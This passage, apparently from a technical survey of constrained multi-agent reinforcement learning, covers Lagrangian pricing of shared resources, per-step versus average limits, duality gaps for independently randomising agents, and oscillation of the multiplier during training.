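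The guarantee depends on the agents' use being independent. If all hundred households switch their heating on and off together, as they might on a cold evening, total use is either 0 or 100. To keep overloads below 1 percent, they would have to draw power less than 1 percent of the time, so mean use would be below one unit. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, so a 1 percent chance of overload per hour gives about a 21 percent chance of at least one overload in a day if the hours are independent.

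### When the multiplier can only rise

In principle, a designer can easily turn an average limit into a per-step one by applying it to max(0, X − L) and setting the permitted average to zero. This quantity is the excess of X over L when there is one and zero otherwise. Because it is never negative, it can average zero only if it is zero at every step.

The price update, however, becomes

λ ← λ + η E[max(0, X − L)].

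The added term is never negative, so the multiplier λ never decreases. If one early batch exceeds the limit, λ stays higher for the rest of training, even if the agents never exceed the limit again. λ therefore acts as a penalty that grows during training. Its final value depends on the step size and the number of rounds, and no longer measures the value of extra capacity.

In the example of the hundred households, the price may have to rise a long way. Suppose a unit is worth 1 to the household that draws it, and all households follow the same policy. When mean use is 50, an extra unit adds to the excess only if at least 50 of the other 99 households are drawing, which has a probability of one half. The price must therefore reach 2 before the group gains by cutting back. When mean use is 39, that probability is only 1.3 percent, and the price must be about 76 to hold use there. Overloads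 still happen at that level, so the price keeps rising, and each further reduction in use requires a larger price increase than the last.

If agents can avoid violations completely, a finite price may be enough to make them do so. Such a price is known in optimisation theory as an exact penalty. The usual guarantee of a finite price does not apply here, because it relies on the Slater condition, which requires some policy to meet every limit with room to spare, and no policy can have a clipped excess below zero. The safe maximum price from the previous section cannot be calculated either, since it requires dividing by the unused allowance, which is zero here.

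*Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation* (2026) takes this approach for radio resources shared by ground and satellite networks. It replaces the limit on every step with a limit of zero on the average excess, then gradually raises the multiplier until all the constraints hold. Alqithami also penalizes only the excess over port capacity in a simulated fleet. Allowing an average excess slightly above zero lets the multiplier fall again, but the constraint is then the CVaR limit of Tabas and colleagues rather than a per-step limit.

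### A large penalty for any violation

*DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023) combines per-step and average limits in another way. Each agent must keep its expected discounted utility above a floor and respect its own limit at every step. Whenever an agent breaks the per-step limit, the method subtracts a large number M from its utility. M must be larger than the maximum amount by which the agent's utility can exceed the floor. A violation is then supposed to push the utility below the floor, so one multiplier per agent can handle both limits. Because an agent's utility can exceed the floor, this multiplier can fall as well as rise.

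The argument works for a single run with an immediate violation, but the floor applies to an average over runs. Suppose utility can exceed the floor by up to 10, and M is 11. An agent that breaks its per-step limit at the first step of half its runs loses 5.5 on average and can stay above the floor. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 reduces utility by only about a third of M. A larger M makes violations rarer, but any finite M still allows a small probability of violation.

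Hassan and colleagues tested the method with two to five agents in two simulated environments, where the per-step limit was a box that the agents had to stay inside. With four and five agents, it earned more reward than CMIX, an earlier method with central training. They report rewards and average utilities but not how often agents left the box, so it is unclear how well the per-step limit held. Each agent's per-step limit was also private, so the agent could check it without knowing what the others did.

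### A price for each hour or each state

A single price applies equally to quiet nights and busy evenings. The planning methods in de Nijs and colleagues' 2017 tests set a separate price for each time step, so a one-day heating schedule with hourly steps has 24 prices. This discourages use in the hours when capacity is scarce. Each hour's limit still holds only on average, so the designer also needs a safety margin.

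A multiplier network sets a separate multiplier for every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) develop one for a single agent in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a single multiplier for the whole problem tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Their constraint applies to F(x), the discounted sum of future violations starting from state x, which is zero only if the agent never breaks the limit after x.

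Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to estimate the prices. Earlier work adjusted the network's weights directly in the direction of the measured violation. But raising the price at one state also changes it at similar states, and Zhang and colleagues found that training oscillated strongly. They instead calculate a target price for each sampled state,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

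and train the network to predict it. The number ρ also sets the size of an extra penalty on the square of the violation, which acts on the policy at once, before the price has had time to respond. Training increases ρ by 1 percent at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum of 5.

Because F(x) is never negative and its limit is zero, these target prices can only rise, like the single price above. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the limit to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. This change also lets the prices fall, but it permits some violations by design. For example, an agent may have a 10 percent chance of one violation at the next step.

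The method achieved the best overall balance of reward and cost among eight algorithms across eight simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. Training was less stable in a variant that adjusted the weights directly, so predicting the target appears to matter. The multipliers also made physical sense, rising around obstacles when the agent moved faster because it needed more room to brake.

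The convergence proof assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and that F(x) is a convex one, which is not generally true in reinforcement learning. Extending the method to a shared limit would also be difficult, because the Lagrange multiplier would depend on the joint state of all agents. A simulator can supply that state during training, but the number of joint states for which the network would have to learn a multiplier grows exponentially with the number of agents.

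### Checking joint actions before they happen

A controller can guarantee a per-step limit by checking the agents' joint action before they carry it out. With masking, agents choose in turn, and once 50 households have taken a unit, the controller removes that option for the rest. With projection, all agents propose actions at the same time, and the controller replaces the joint proposal with the closest permitted one. For charging cars, it might reduce every charging rate by the same proportion.

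The controller must know the capacity, every agent's proposal and how much each action uses, and it must respond before the agents act. At least one permitted joint action must also exist. Households can always draw nothing, but two robots moving quickly towards each other may have no safe action left. To avoid this, the controller must predict the problem several steps earlier, which requires a model of how the robots move.

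The loss of reward can be very small. The hundred households need more than 50 units in 46 percent of hours, but the shortfall averages only 2 units over all hours. The controller can therefore give them 48 of the 50 units they need on average, with no overloads. With the safety margin, they get an average of 39 units, and overloads still happen in 1 percent of hours.

This controller can stay within capacity without a price, but it has to decide which agents go without the resource. The survey by de Nijs and colleagues describes basing this decision on the expected value each agent would gain or lose by departing from its intended action. It also notes that agents can plan to use more of the resource when a later check guarantees that the limit is met. A price is still useful in training because it reflects the loss an agent's use imposes on the others and gives the agent a reason to move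 flexible demand to quieter hours.

Constant coordination takes computation and communication. *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (De Nijs and Stuckey, 2020) lets agents follow their existing plans and replan only when the risk of violating the limit becomes too high. This can reduce computation and increase reward compared with naive replanning, while still respecting the limit.

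### Dividing the resource in advance

Fixed quotas also guarantee a per-step limit if no agent can ever use more than its quota. The agents need no information about each other, but whoever sets the quotas must know how much each agent could use in the worst case and how much it would gain from different amounts.

Quotas can greatly reduce reward. If 50 of the hundred households may each use one unit and the other 50 may use none, only half of those with a quota use it in an average hour. The households then receive 25 units, compared with 48 under a controller. In an example from *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014), the best single division gives everything to one agent and leaves the other idle throughout.

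De Nijs and colleagues built a test in 2017 to show how much reward a fixed division can lose. Chance decides which of n agents can claim a single prize, and on average one agent can. A fixed division assigns the prize to one agent in advance, so its reward relative to policies that meet the limit on average falls in proportion to 1/n. Finding a good division can also take a long time. In their heating problem, both division methods exceeded the one-hour time limit with only four agents.

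The agents don't need a price while they are running, but a price can help to calculate their quotas. One of the two methods in that comparison prices the resource, then uses a greedy procedure to turn the result into a division that respects the limit. *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, 2019) also suggests quotas as a fallback when a communication failure makes it impossible to reallocate resources in real time.

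### Tracking the remaining budget

Under a cumulative budget, agents can take the remaining amount as an extra input, which is a form of state augmentation. A ship with this input can slow down when the fleet's allowance is running low and speed up when earlier voyages used less than expected.

The survey by de Nijs and colleagues describes a planning method of this kind for discounted budgets. After every step, it subtracts the expected use from the remaining budget and divides the result by γ. Because it subtracts expected rather than actual use, the budget still holds only on average. To make the limit strict, a designer can subtract the measured use and remove every action that might use more than remains. The agents then need an up-to-date total for the whole team and a rule for simultaneous actions, since two ships could otherwise both claim the last tonne.

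An optimal policy that tracks the budget loses only the reward that any policy must lose under a strict limit. Computing such a policy is hard, however. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) notes that the number of joint states is the product of the agents' individual state counts, and that exact methods remain practical only for a few dozen agents.

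A policy that tracks the remaining budget does not need a separate multiplier, because it can compare the value of using a unit now with the value of keeping it. Suppose a ship has one unit of allowance left and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1. On the last day, it should accept any offer, which is worth 0.5 on average. On the day before, it should accept only an offer above 0.5, which makes the unit worth 0.625 at the start of that day. One day earlier, the offer must exceed 0.625. These thresholds play the role of a multiplier, but they change with the time and budget left, whereas a trained multiplier usually stays fixed for the whole run. Calculating them exactly for a large fleet requires solving the joint problem, so a common multiplier can still serve as an approximation.

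## When a price is enough and when it is not

Strong duality holds for the three plants, so the lowest bound from pricing equals the most they can earn within the cap. In some other problems, the lowest bound is higher than the most any permitted policy can earn, and the difference is the duality gap. The gap is zero for a single agent under mild conditions, but it can be large for a team whose members randomise independently.

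### The argument for a single agent

Paternain and colleagues derive the zero gap from three premises:

1. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the occupancy measure.
2. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two achievable tables of time shares is achievable too.
3. The Slater condition holds: some policy stays within every limit with room to spare.

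Linearity follows from the earlier formulas for reward and cost. To see why the set is convex, suppose policy A spends 80 percent of its discounted time in a storm zone, where it always sails slowly, while policy B spends 20 percent of its discounted time there and always sails fast. The ship could toss a coin before each voyage to choose which policy to follow throughout. A single policy can achieve the same average shares of time without the coin. In the storm zone it sails slowly with probability 0.8, because A accounts for 80 percent of the time that the coin-tossing ship spends there.

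Linearity and convexity together determine the shape of the curve P(d), the best reward achievable under a limit of d. Take the best policies for limits of 4 and 6. Averaging their time shares gives a policy whose cost is at most 5 and whose reward is the average of the two rewards, so P(5) is at least that average. The curve is therefore concave, and at any limit d inside its range a straight line can touch it from above. Let λ be the slope of that line. A policy with reward J and cost C then satisfies

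J ≤ P(C) ≤ P(d) + λ(C − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives J − λ(C − d) ≤ P(d). The left side is the Lagrangian, so at this price it is at most P(d) for every policy. The bound therefore equals P(d), the best permitted reward.

The Slater condition keeps the price finite. If no policy could stay strictly below the limit, d would be at the left end of the curve, where the touching line can be vertical. For example, if the best reward is √d and the limit is 0, a price of λ gives an upper bound of 1/(4λ), which exceeds the true value of zero at every finite price. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear program and has no duality gap even without this condition. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard source for that theory. Paternain and colleagues cover continuous states and actions.

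### What neural-network policies add

A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Suppose that for any policy, the network can represent one whose action probabilities in each state differ from the original's by at most ε in total. These errors could build up over many actions, but Paternain and colleagues prove that the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1.

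If rewards and costs are discounted averages per step, the bound that pricing gives over network policies falls below the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + B Σₖ λₖ) ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and the λₖ are the right prices for slightly tighter limits. A more flexible network has a smaller ε, so its loss can be as small as the designer likes.

Paternain and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can cross a grid by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a detour over a safe one. It must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When they computed the best route exactly at every price, the gap practically vanished. When they took only a single policy gradient step per price, the gap shrank more slowly. They then merged neighbouring cells, which forced the agent to behave the same way throughout each merged block. The gap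 grew as the blocks grew, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

They acknowledge that networks in practice usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they can't approximate every distribution. The ship in the earlier example should sail fast half the time and slowly half the time. If its network outputs one bell curve over speeds, it will instead mostly sail at speeds in between or spread its choices widely.

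The convergence guarantee also assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best possible priced reward at every price. This is a strong assumption for one agent and a stronger one for a team, as the next example shows.

### Two plants that earn only together

Two plants each make one half of a product. They earn 2 if both run and nothing otherwise. Each plant that runs uses one unit of a resource, and expected total use may not exceed 1. Both plants decide once, at the same time, whether to run.

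If the plants run independently with probabilities p and q, on average they earn 2pq and use p + q units. The best choice within the limit is p = q = 1/2, which earns 1/2. Half the time, exactly one plant runs, using a unit without earning anything. If the plants can instead observe the same coin toss, they can both run on heads and both stay off on tails. Expected use is still 1, but they now earn 1 on average.

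At a price of λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is

D(λ) = max(λ, 2 − λ).

The first term is the value when both plants stay idle, and the second is the value when both run. The bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 1. Independent plants can earn only 1/2, so the duality gap is 1/2.

The proof for a single agent fails here because the curve of maximum earnings against the limit bends upwards. With a limit of L units, for L between 0 and 2, independent plants earn at most L²/2. A line that stays above this curve can't touch it at L = 1. The lowest such line joins the point where both plants are idle to the point where both always run, and at L = 1 it is 1/2 above the curve.

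No price makes independent plants choose the best permitted policy. Below a price of 1, both should run, which uses 2 units. Above 1, both should stay idle. At exactly 1, running together and staying idle both give a priced reward of 0, while deciding by independent coin tosses gives −1/2.

The plants may also fail to learn to run together when doing so is worthwhile. At a price of 0.5, they would gain 1 after charges if both ran. But if one plant runs less than a quarter of the time, the other loses by running more often, because it pays for each unit and rarely has a partner. Two plants that start almost idle will therefore learn to stay idle, and the price update will respond to the unused capacity, not to the coordination problem.

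### Why independence breaks the argument

The example is a special case of a general result. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem of a cooperative team as the usual linear program over occupancy measures plus one extra set of conditions. For every agent i, state s and joint action a, independent policies must satisfy

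μ(s, a) μ(s) = μ(s, aᵢ) μ(s, a₋ᵢ).

Here μ(s) is the share of time spent in state s, μ(s, aᵢ) is the share in which agent i takes its part of the joint action there, and μ(s, a₋ᵢ) is the share in which the other agents take theirs. The shared coin violates this condition because, for the joint action in which both plants run, the left side is 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 and the right side is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.

The condition multiplies unknowns together, so the permitted occupancy measures no longer form a convex set. For example, two agents can both always run or both always idle without a shared signal, but they need one to achieve the average of those two occupancy measures. Chen, Huang and Zhou add that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for linear programs with such quadratic equations. The difficulty arises only when a team has a limit, because a single agent with a limit can solve a linear program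 and a team without a limit always has a deterministic optimal policy.

The same fact about deterministic policies explains the size of the gap. At a fixed price, the team faces a problem without a limit, so some deterministic joint policy is best. Agents can follow this policy independently because it has no random choices to coordinate. Every price therefore gives the same bound for independent agents as for a team that coordinates its random choices. A coordinated team is equivalent to a single agent that chooses joint actions, so by the argument above it has no gap. When all agents observe the full state, the gap for independent agents therefore equals what the team would gain from coordinating its random choices.

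Chen, Huang and Zhou construct a case with two agents, one state and γ = 1/2. Each agent picks 0 or 1 at every step, and the team earns 1 when the picks match. The discounted number of steps with two 0s and the discounted number with two 1s must each be at least 1/8. Independent agents do best if each picks 0 with probability 1/4 (or 3/4), which earns 5/4. Agents with a shared signal can meet both requirements and earn the maximum of 2 by always matching, on 0 at some steps and on 1 at others. The lowest upper bound from pricing is also 2, so the gap between that bound and what independent agents can earn is 3/4. Both prices are zero at that bound, even though the agents still have to act to meet each requirement. Games between self-interested agents can have a similar gap.

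Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues had already noticed the practical problem in teams with a limit on expected resource use. They describe it as miscoordination caused by randomised policies, and argue that a constrained Markov decision process with several agents does not fully capture such a team.

Independent policies cause no gap when the limit is the only thing that connects the agents. Each agent then has its own occupancy measure, which ranges over a convex set, and team reward and resource use are linear in these separate measures. The single-agent argument therefore applies again, and one price is enough. For example, two plants that each earn 1 by running alone earn 1 in total under the limit, whether or not they share a coin flip. The gap comes from agents whose choices earn more, or use less of the resource, in combination. This happens with joint deliveries and traffic, but may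 not happen with buildings that share only a power line.

### What the gap does to training

Chen, Huang and Zhou also analyse a primal-dual method that nearly solves the team's problem at each price before updating the price. After T training rounds, it picks one round at random and uses the joint policy from that round. Any shortfall in expected reward is at most of order 1/√T. Their bound on the violation has a similar term plus 2Δ, where Δ is the duality gap, which does not shrink with T, so more training may not remove the violation.

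However, the 2Δ figure is unreliable. In the paper's matching example, the method alternates between a policy that always picks 0 and one that always picks 1, so it misses one of the requirements by 1/8 in every round. The theorem weights each violation by the maximum allowed price, which is at least 14.7 here, so the weighted violation is at least 1.83 in every round, while 2Δ is only 1.5. The proof compares the actual prices with a reference price that changes each round, but the preceding inequality holds only for a fixed reference. The example still supports the qualitative conclusion, since each individual policy breaks a requirement.

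An average over the rounds meets both requirements, because the agents match on 0 half the time and on 1 the other half. But all the agents must use policies from the same round, so the random choice of round is a shared signal.

Chen, Huang and Zhou propose an alternative without prices. In each round, their method checks the requirements in random order. If it finds one that the current policy misses by more than a set tolerance, every agent updates its policy solely to come closer to meeting that requirement. If it finds none, every agent updates its policy to improve the reward. The agents update independently, each giving more probability to actions with a higher expected return given what the others currently do.

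This avoids the duality gap but introduces another error, which Chen, Huang and Zhou call the advantage gap. It is the largest difference between the benefit of a joint action and the sum of the benefits from each agent changing its own action alone. If both plants in the earlier example are idle, running together would gain them 2, but neither gains anything by running alone. The advantage gap for reward is therefore 2, which is the most they can earn, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for them. When the benefit of a joint action is always close to the sum of the individual benefits, the advantage gap is small and the method has a strong guarantee.

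Neither method is always better. In the matching example, the method without prices approaches the best independent policy if the steps are small and the starting policies lie within a limited region. In simulations from five such starting points, agents using this method met both requirements after about 2,500 updates, while agents using the primal-dual method never did.

In the second example, the two agents earn 1 only when both pick 0, and they must make the same choice at least 90 percent of the time. The primal-dual method finds the best policy in one round, because always picking 0 both maximizes the reward and meets the matching requirement. The method without prices fails if the agents' initial probabilities of picking 0 add up to exactly 1. Each agent then moves towards the other's more common choice, so one becomes more likely to pick 0 and the other less likely by the same amount.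 Both probabilities approach one half, and the agents never match more than half the time. This failure depends on the sum staying at exactly 1, which the noise in real training would probably disturb.

### Sharing a signal or taking turns

A designer can often provide a shared signal easily. Before the plants start operating, the training program stores the same list of random numbers in each one. Each plant's policy takes the current number as an extra input, which is a simple form of state augmentation. The plants need synchronised clocks but don't have to communicate. If there is only one limit and all agents observe the full state, a single biased coin toss per run is enough, because some mixture of two deterministic joint policies is optimal.

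The risk depends on how often the agents draw a new signal. If the two plants toss one coin for a whole year, they use twice the average allowance in half of all years. If they toss it every day, their annual use stays close to the average. Either way, they use 2 units together whenever they run, so a shared coin can't meet a per-step limit of 1.

Agents that make the same decision repeatedly can follow a schedule instead of tossing a coin, using the step number as their shared signal. If both plants run only on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, and γ = 0.99, those steps carry 49.7 percent of the discounted weight. The plants then stay within an average of 1 unit and earn 0.995. Less regular schedules can use the allowance exactly whenever γ is at least 1/2.

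A schedule also removes the gap of 3/4 in the matching example. If both agents pick 1 at the fourth step and 0 at all other steps, the fourth step contributes γ³ = 1/8, which exactly meets the requirement for 1s. The agents always match and earn 2. The gap exists only because Chen, Huang and Zhou consider policies that depend on the current state, which never changes in this example.

Taking turns is harder when the state changes slowly. A fleet needs time to switch from one set of routes to another, and it may earn little while the ships move into position. Over a long horizon it can switch rarely, which keeps this loss small. But if a decision is irreversible, such as whether to build a plant, the agents can't take turns, and only a shared random signal helps.

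### A strong duality claim for teams without a shared signal

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, reach the opposite conclusion. They study teams whose agents have both private and shared observations, and state that strong duality holds even though every agent randomises independently. If this were correct, the two plants could not have a duality gap.

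Khan and Subramanian's proof lets each agent draw its entire policy at the start from its own probability distribution. The draws are independent, so this does not expand what the team can do. They then apply a minimax theorem to swap the order of optimising over policies and prices. The theorem requires the Lagrangian, which they minimise, to be convex over these independent mixtures. They justify this by noting that an expectation is linear in the probability distribution.

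The linearity holds, but it does not give the required convexity. In one independent mixture both plants always run, and in another both always stay idle. Averaging these two distributions over joint policies gives the shared coin, which is not an independent mixture, so the set of independent mixtures is not convex under this averaging. Averaging each plant's distribution separately makes the set convex, but then the Lagrangian is not convex. At a price of zero, the Lagrangian is minus the team's earnings, which is −2 when both plants run and 0 when both are idle. At the midpoint, where each plant runs independently with probability 1/2, a convex function would be at most −1, but the Lagrangian is −1/2.

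The problem is more than a missing step in the proof. Suppose the plants repeat their decision forever with γ = 0.1, and their discounted average use is limited to 1. This example satisfies all the theorem's assumptions. It has a single state, two actions per plant and bounded costs, and staying idle keeps use strictly below the limit. Pricing still gives a bound of 1, which the plants can reach if they share a coin flip.

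Plants that act independently can't earn 1, even if they remember everything they have observed. The first step carries 90 percent of the weight, so running together for certain then would use 1.8, which exceeds the allowance of 1. If they use the whole allowance on the first step, each can run with probability 0.556, and they earn 0.556. If they instead run together at every later step, they use 0.2 and earn 0.2. The remaining 0.8 earns 0.356 at the first step, again for a total of 0.556. No other split earns more. The gap is therefore 0.444, and the theorem is false in this form.

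Khan and Subramanian's longer paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), repeats the step and uses the result to support a primal-dual learning method. In that method, an imaginary coordinator sees only the common observations and tells each agent how to respond to its private ones. The coordinator must choose these instructions without randomising so that independent agents can reproduce them, but this also rules out the signal that would close the gap.

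*A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*, the version they presented at a conference in December 2023, repairs the proof by changing the problem. The team now draws all its agents' policies together from one joint distribution. Any average of two joint distributions is another joint distribution, so the set of joint distributions is convex, and the Lagrangian is linear on it. After the draw, each agent still randomises its own actions independently. Strong duality therefore holds for teams whose agents have different information, as long as the agents share one random draw at the start.

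### Larger teams

The gap might disappear in a very large team, because individual agents' random choices average out. Mean-field methods build on this averaging. They replace many identical agents with an infinite population, in which each agent responds only to the distribution of the others' states and actions.

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, prove that this replacement works for constrained teams. They compare the best average reward of N agents with the best reward of an infinite population under a slightly tighter limit. For large enough N, the difference is at most of order

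(√X + √U)/√N,

where X and U are the numbers of states and actions available to each agent. With 10 states and 5 actions, this expression is 0.54 for 100 agents and 0.054 for 10,000, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem.

The tighter limit is necessary because a policy that only just meets the limit in an infinite population may exceed it in a finite one. With this margin, the policy for the infinite population also meets the original limit when N agents use it, and its reward is nearly as high as that of the best policy for those agents. The theorem assumes that a version of the Slater condition holds and that rewards, costs and transitions change smoothly with the population's behaviour. When agents react strongly to one another, it also requires a small discount factor, which restricts it to short horizons.

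This result bounds the error from replacing N agents with infinitely many, but it doesn't bound the duality gap, which can remain as N grows, as a larger version of the two-plant example shows. Suppose each of N plants earns nothing if idle and, if running, a reward equal to the fraction of the other plants that are running. Each plant decides once whether to run, and on average at most half of them may run. Plants that decide independently do best by each running with probability 1/2, which earns 1/4 per plant on average. If one fair coin flip decides whether they all run or all stay idle, they earn 1/2 per plant on average, which equals the bound from pricing. The gap is 1/4 per plant for every N, because averaging over many plants removes fluctuations in the fraction running but doesn't make the plants run at the same time.

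Mondal and colleagues also propose a primal-dual algorithm for the infinite population. They treat the population as a single agent, which lets them use single-agent convergence results. They prove that the number of samples needed to reach an error of e grows as 1/e⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many samples. But the single-agent duality argument applies only if this agent can randomise over instructions to the whole population, which again requires the actual agents to follow a shared signal.

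## Why the multiplier oscillates

Training may not settle at the right multiplier even when one exists. In a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, Stooke and colleagues found that both the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. Such oscillations have several causes, and a smaller step size fixes only some of them.

### A price that adds up past violations

As long as the price stays above zero, repeating the price update k times gives

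λₖ = λ₀ + η Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ (Cⱼ − d).

The multiplier equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses (use minus the limit). Control engineers call this integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while use is above the limit, even if use is already falling fast, and peaks only when use returns to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, so use drops below the limit and has to stay there for a while before the multiplier comes back down.

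If the excess rises and falls in a regular wave that repeats every 40 rounds, the multiplier follows the same wave 10 rounds later. This quarter-cycle delay is a 90-degree phase shift. Stooke and colleagues observed it in their robot task and describe it as typical of badly tuned integral controllers.

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the motion that results. Let x be the list of the policy's weights and g(x) = C(x) − d the excess. If the weights continuously follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, and the price changes at α times the excess, then

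dx/dt = ∇J − λ∇g and dλ/dt = αg.

Differentiating the first equation with respect to time and inserting the second gives

x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0, with A = −∇²J + λ∇²g.

The same kind of equation describes a mass on a spring in a thick liquid. The last term pulls the policy back to the limit, as the spring would, and A x′ slows it down, as the liquid would. The damping matrix A contains second derivatives, so the damping depends on how strongly reward and cost curve as the policy's weights change. Platt and Barr consider an equality constraint. For an upper limit, the equation applies only while the price is positive.

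The convergence proof uses an energy, ½|x′|² + ½αg², which changes at the rate −x′ᵀA x′. If A damps motion in every direction and the weights stay bounded, the energy falls to zero and the policy settles on the constraint. If A is zero, the energy stays constant and the oscillation never ends.

The three plants from the earlier example have damping. Suppose they no longer jump to their best response, and each instead changes its use at a rate equal to its marginal gain minus the price. Total use U then follows

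U″ + U′ + 3α(U − 9) = 0.

If α is at most 1/12, total use settles at the cap of 9 without oscillating. Above 1/12, it swings around the cap, and the swings gradually die out. Raising α further makes the swings faster, but they take just as long to die out because the damping stays the same. Platt and Barr report that in their method, a stronger constraint term can lengthen the time to convergence. If the plants learned half as fast, oscillation would begin at 1/24, so slower learners need a smaller α to avoid it.

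### A plant that is indifferent at the right price

Platt and Barr also describe a task in which the damping disappeared. They tried to recover a grid with exactly one "on" cell in each row and column from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and the basic method oscillated without settling. In a constrained Markov decision process, reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the Lagrangian has no curvature there either.

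One plant is enough to show the effect. It runs with probability p, earns 1 when it runs, and may run at most half the time. Its Lagrangian is

L = p − λ(p − 1/2) = (1 − λ)p + λ/2.

The plant should always run when the multiplier is below 1 and never run when it is above 1. At exactly 1, running and not running are equally good, as with the two speeds of the earlier ship, so the multiplier alone does not lead the plant to the solution, p = 1/2. In an experiment in *ReLOAD* (2023), maximising the penalised reward with the multiplier fixed at its optimal value did not perform as well as a method that adjusts the policy and multiplier together.

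Suppose the plant always finds its best response, the price starts at 0.98 and η is 0.1. The plant always runs and exceeds its allowance by 0.5, which raises the price to 1.03. At that price it never runs, so the price falls back to 0.98. A smaller η keeps the price closer to 1, but the plant still switches between always running and never running. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the dual function. When several policies are best at the same price, the function may have a kink there instead of a single slope. For this plant, the slope jumps from −1/2 to 1/2 at a price of 1.

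If the plant learns gradually, the jumps become a circle. Gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, gives

dp/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = p − 1/2.

The squared distance from the solution is (p − 1/2)² + (λ − 1)². It changes at the rate

2(p − 1/2)(1 − λ) + 2(λ − 1)(p − 1/2) = 0.

Policy and price therefore circle the point (1/2, 1) and never get closer to it.

Real training takes finite steps. If policy and price update simultaneously, each step follows a tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step multiplies the distance from the center by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5 percent per step, or 37 percent per circuit of 63 steps. A plant that starts at a distance of 0.1 can reach p = 0 or p = 1 after about 320 steps. The bounds on p and λ then limit the swings, but the plant keeps moving between running almost always and almost never.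 With η = 0.01, the distance still grows by 3 percent per circuit. In the training round described earlier, the policy update uses the new price, which stops the outward spiral but not the cycling.

A neural network usually sets the log-odds of running rather than p itself. The natural policy gradient, a common update rule, changes the log-odds in this example by η(1 − λ) per step. For very small steps, the path is still a closed loop around the same point, but no longer a circle. Lu and colleagues tested a primal-dual method with this rule on a constrained choice between two actions, and its policies oscillated. The method also oscillated in a small grid world in Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*.

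Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observed the oscillation in a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward conflict with the constraint, because a constraint that is easy to meet causes no oscillation. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A higher learning rate made the oscillation faster but did not reduce its size.

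### Many agents answering one price

Each of the three plants has a single best response at every price, because each further unit is worth less to it than the last. Their price can still oscillate if its steps are too large. It rose smoothly to 2 with η = 0.2, but it never reaches 2 with η = 0.7.

When the multiplier is 0, the plants use 15 units, 6 more than the cap, and the multiplier jumps to 4.2. The third plant then shuts down and the other two cut their use to 1.8 and 0.8, for a total of 2.6, which is 6.4 below the cap. The update would take the multiplier to −0.28, so the method sets it to 0, and the cycle starts again. Average use is 8.8, which meets the cap of 9, but every other round exceeds the cap by 6 units. The plants' total gain averages 25.7, compared with 32.5 at the right multiplier.

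To find the largest safe step, take n plants of this kind. Each uses bᵢ − λ, so if the price rises by 1, total use falls by n. Let λ* be the price at which total use equals the cap. At any other price the excess is −n(λ − λ*), and the update gives

λₖ₊₁ − λ* = (1 − nη)(λₖ − λ*).

The distance to the right price shrinks only if 1 − nη lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2/n.

With n plants, a step size between 1/n and 2/n makes the multiplier overshoot its equilibrium value every round, but by less each time. Above 2/n, the overshoots grow. For three plants, 2/n is about 0.667, and a step size of 0.7 multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −1.1 each round. If the equilibrium is 2 and the multiplier starts at 2.1, it moves further from 2 until, after a little over 30 rounds, it alternates between 0 and 4.2.

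The calculation counts only active plants, because a plant that has shut down does not react to small changes in the price. This is one reason the swings stop growing.

Each plant responds sensibly to the price, but the price update depends on the sum of their responses, so the limit on the step shrinks as the number of plants grows. With 400 such plants, matching the number of agents in the largest task of Cao and colleagues, the limit would be 0.005 instead of 0.667. Dividing the excess by the cap removes this dependence when the cap grows in proportion to the number of agents. With a cap of 3 units per plant, each update then multiplies the distance to the right price by 1 − η/3, however many plants there are.

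Network engineers met the same problem when they priced bandwidth. In the scheme of Low and Lapsley (1999), *Optimization Flow Control*, every link in a computer network charges a price, and each data source chooses its sending rate from the sum of the prices along its path. Their limit on the step size depends on the longest path and on how many sources share the most congested link. For sources whose gains curve as the plants' do, the condition in *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Networked Optimization* (2012) is

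η < 2/(l·s),

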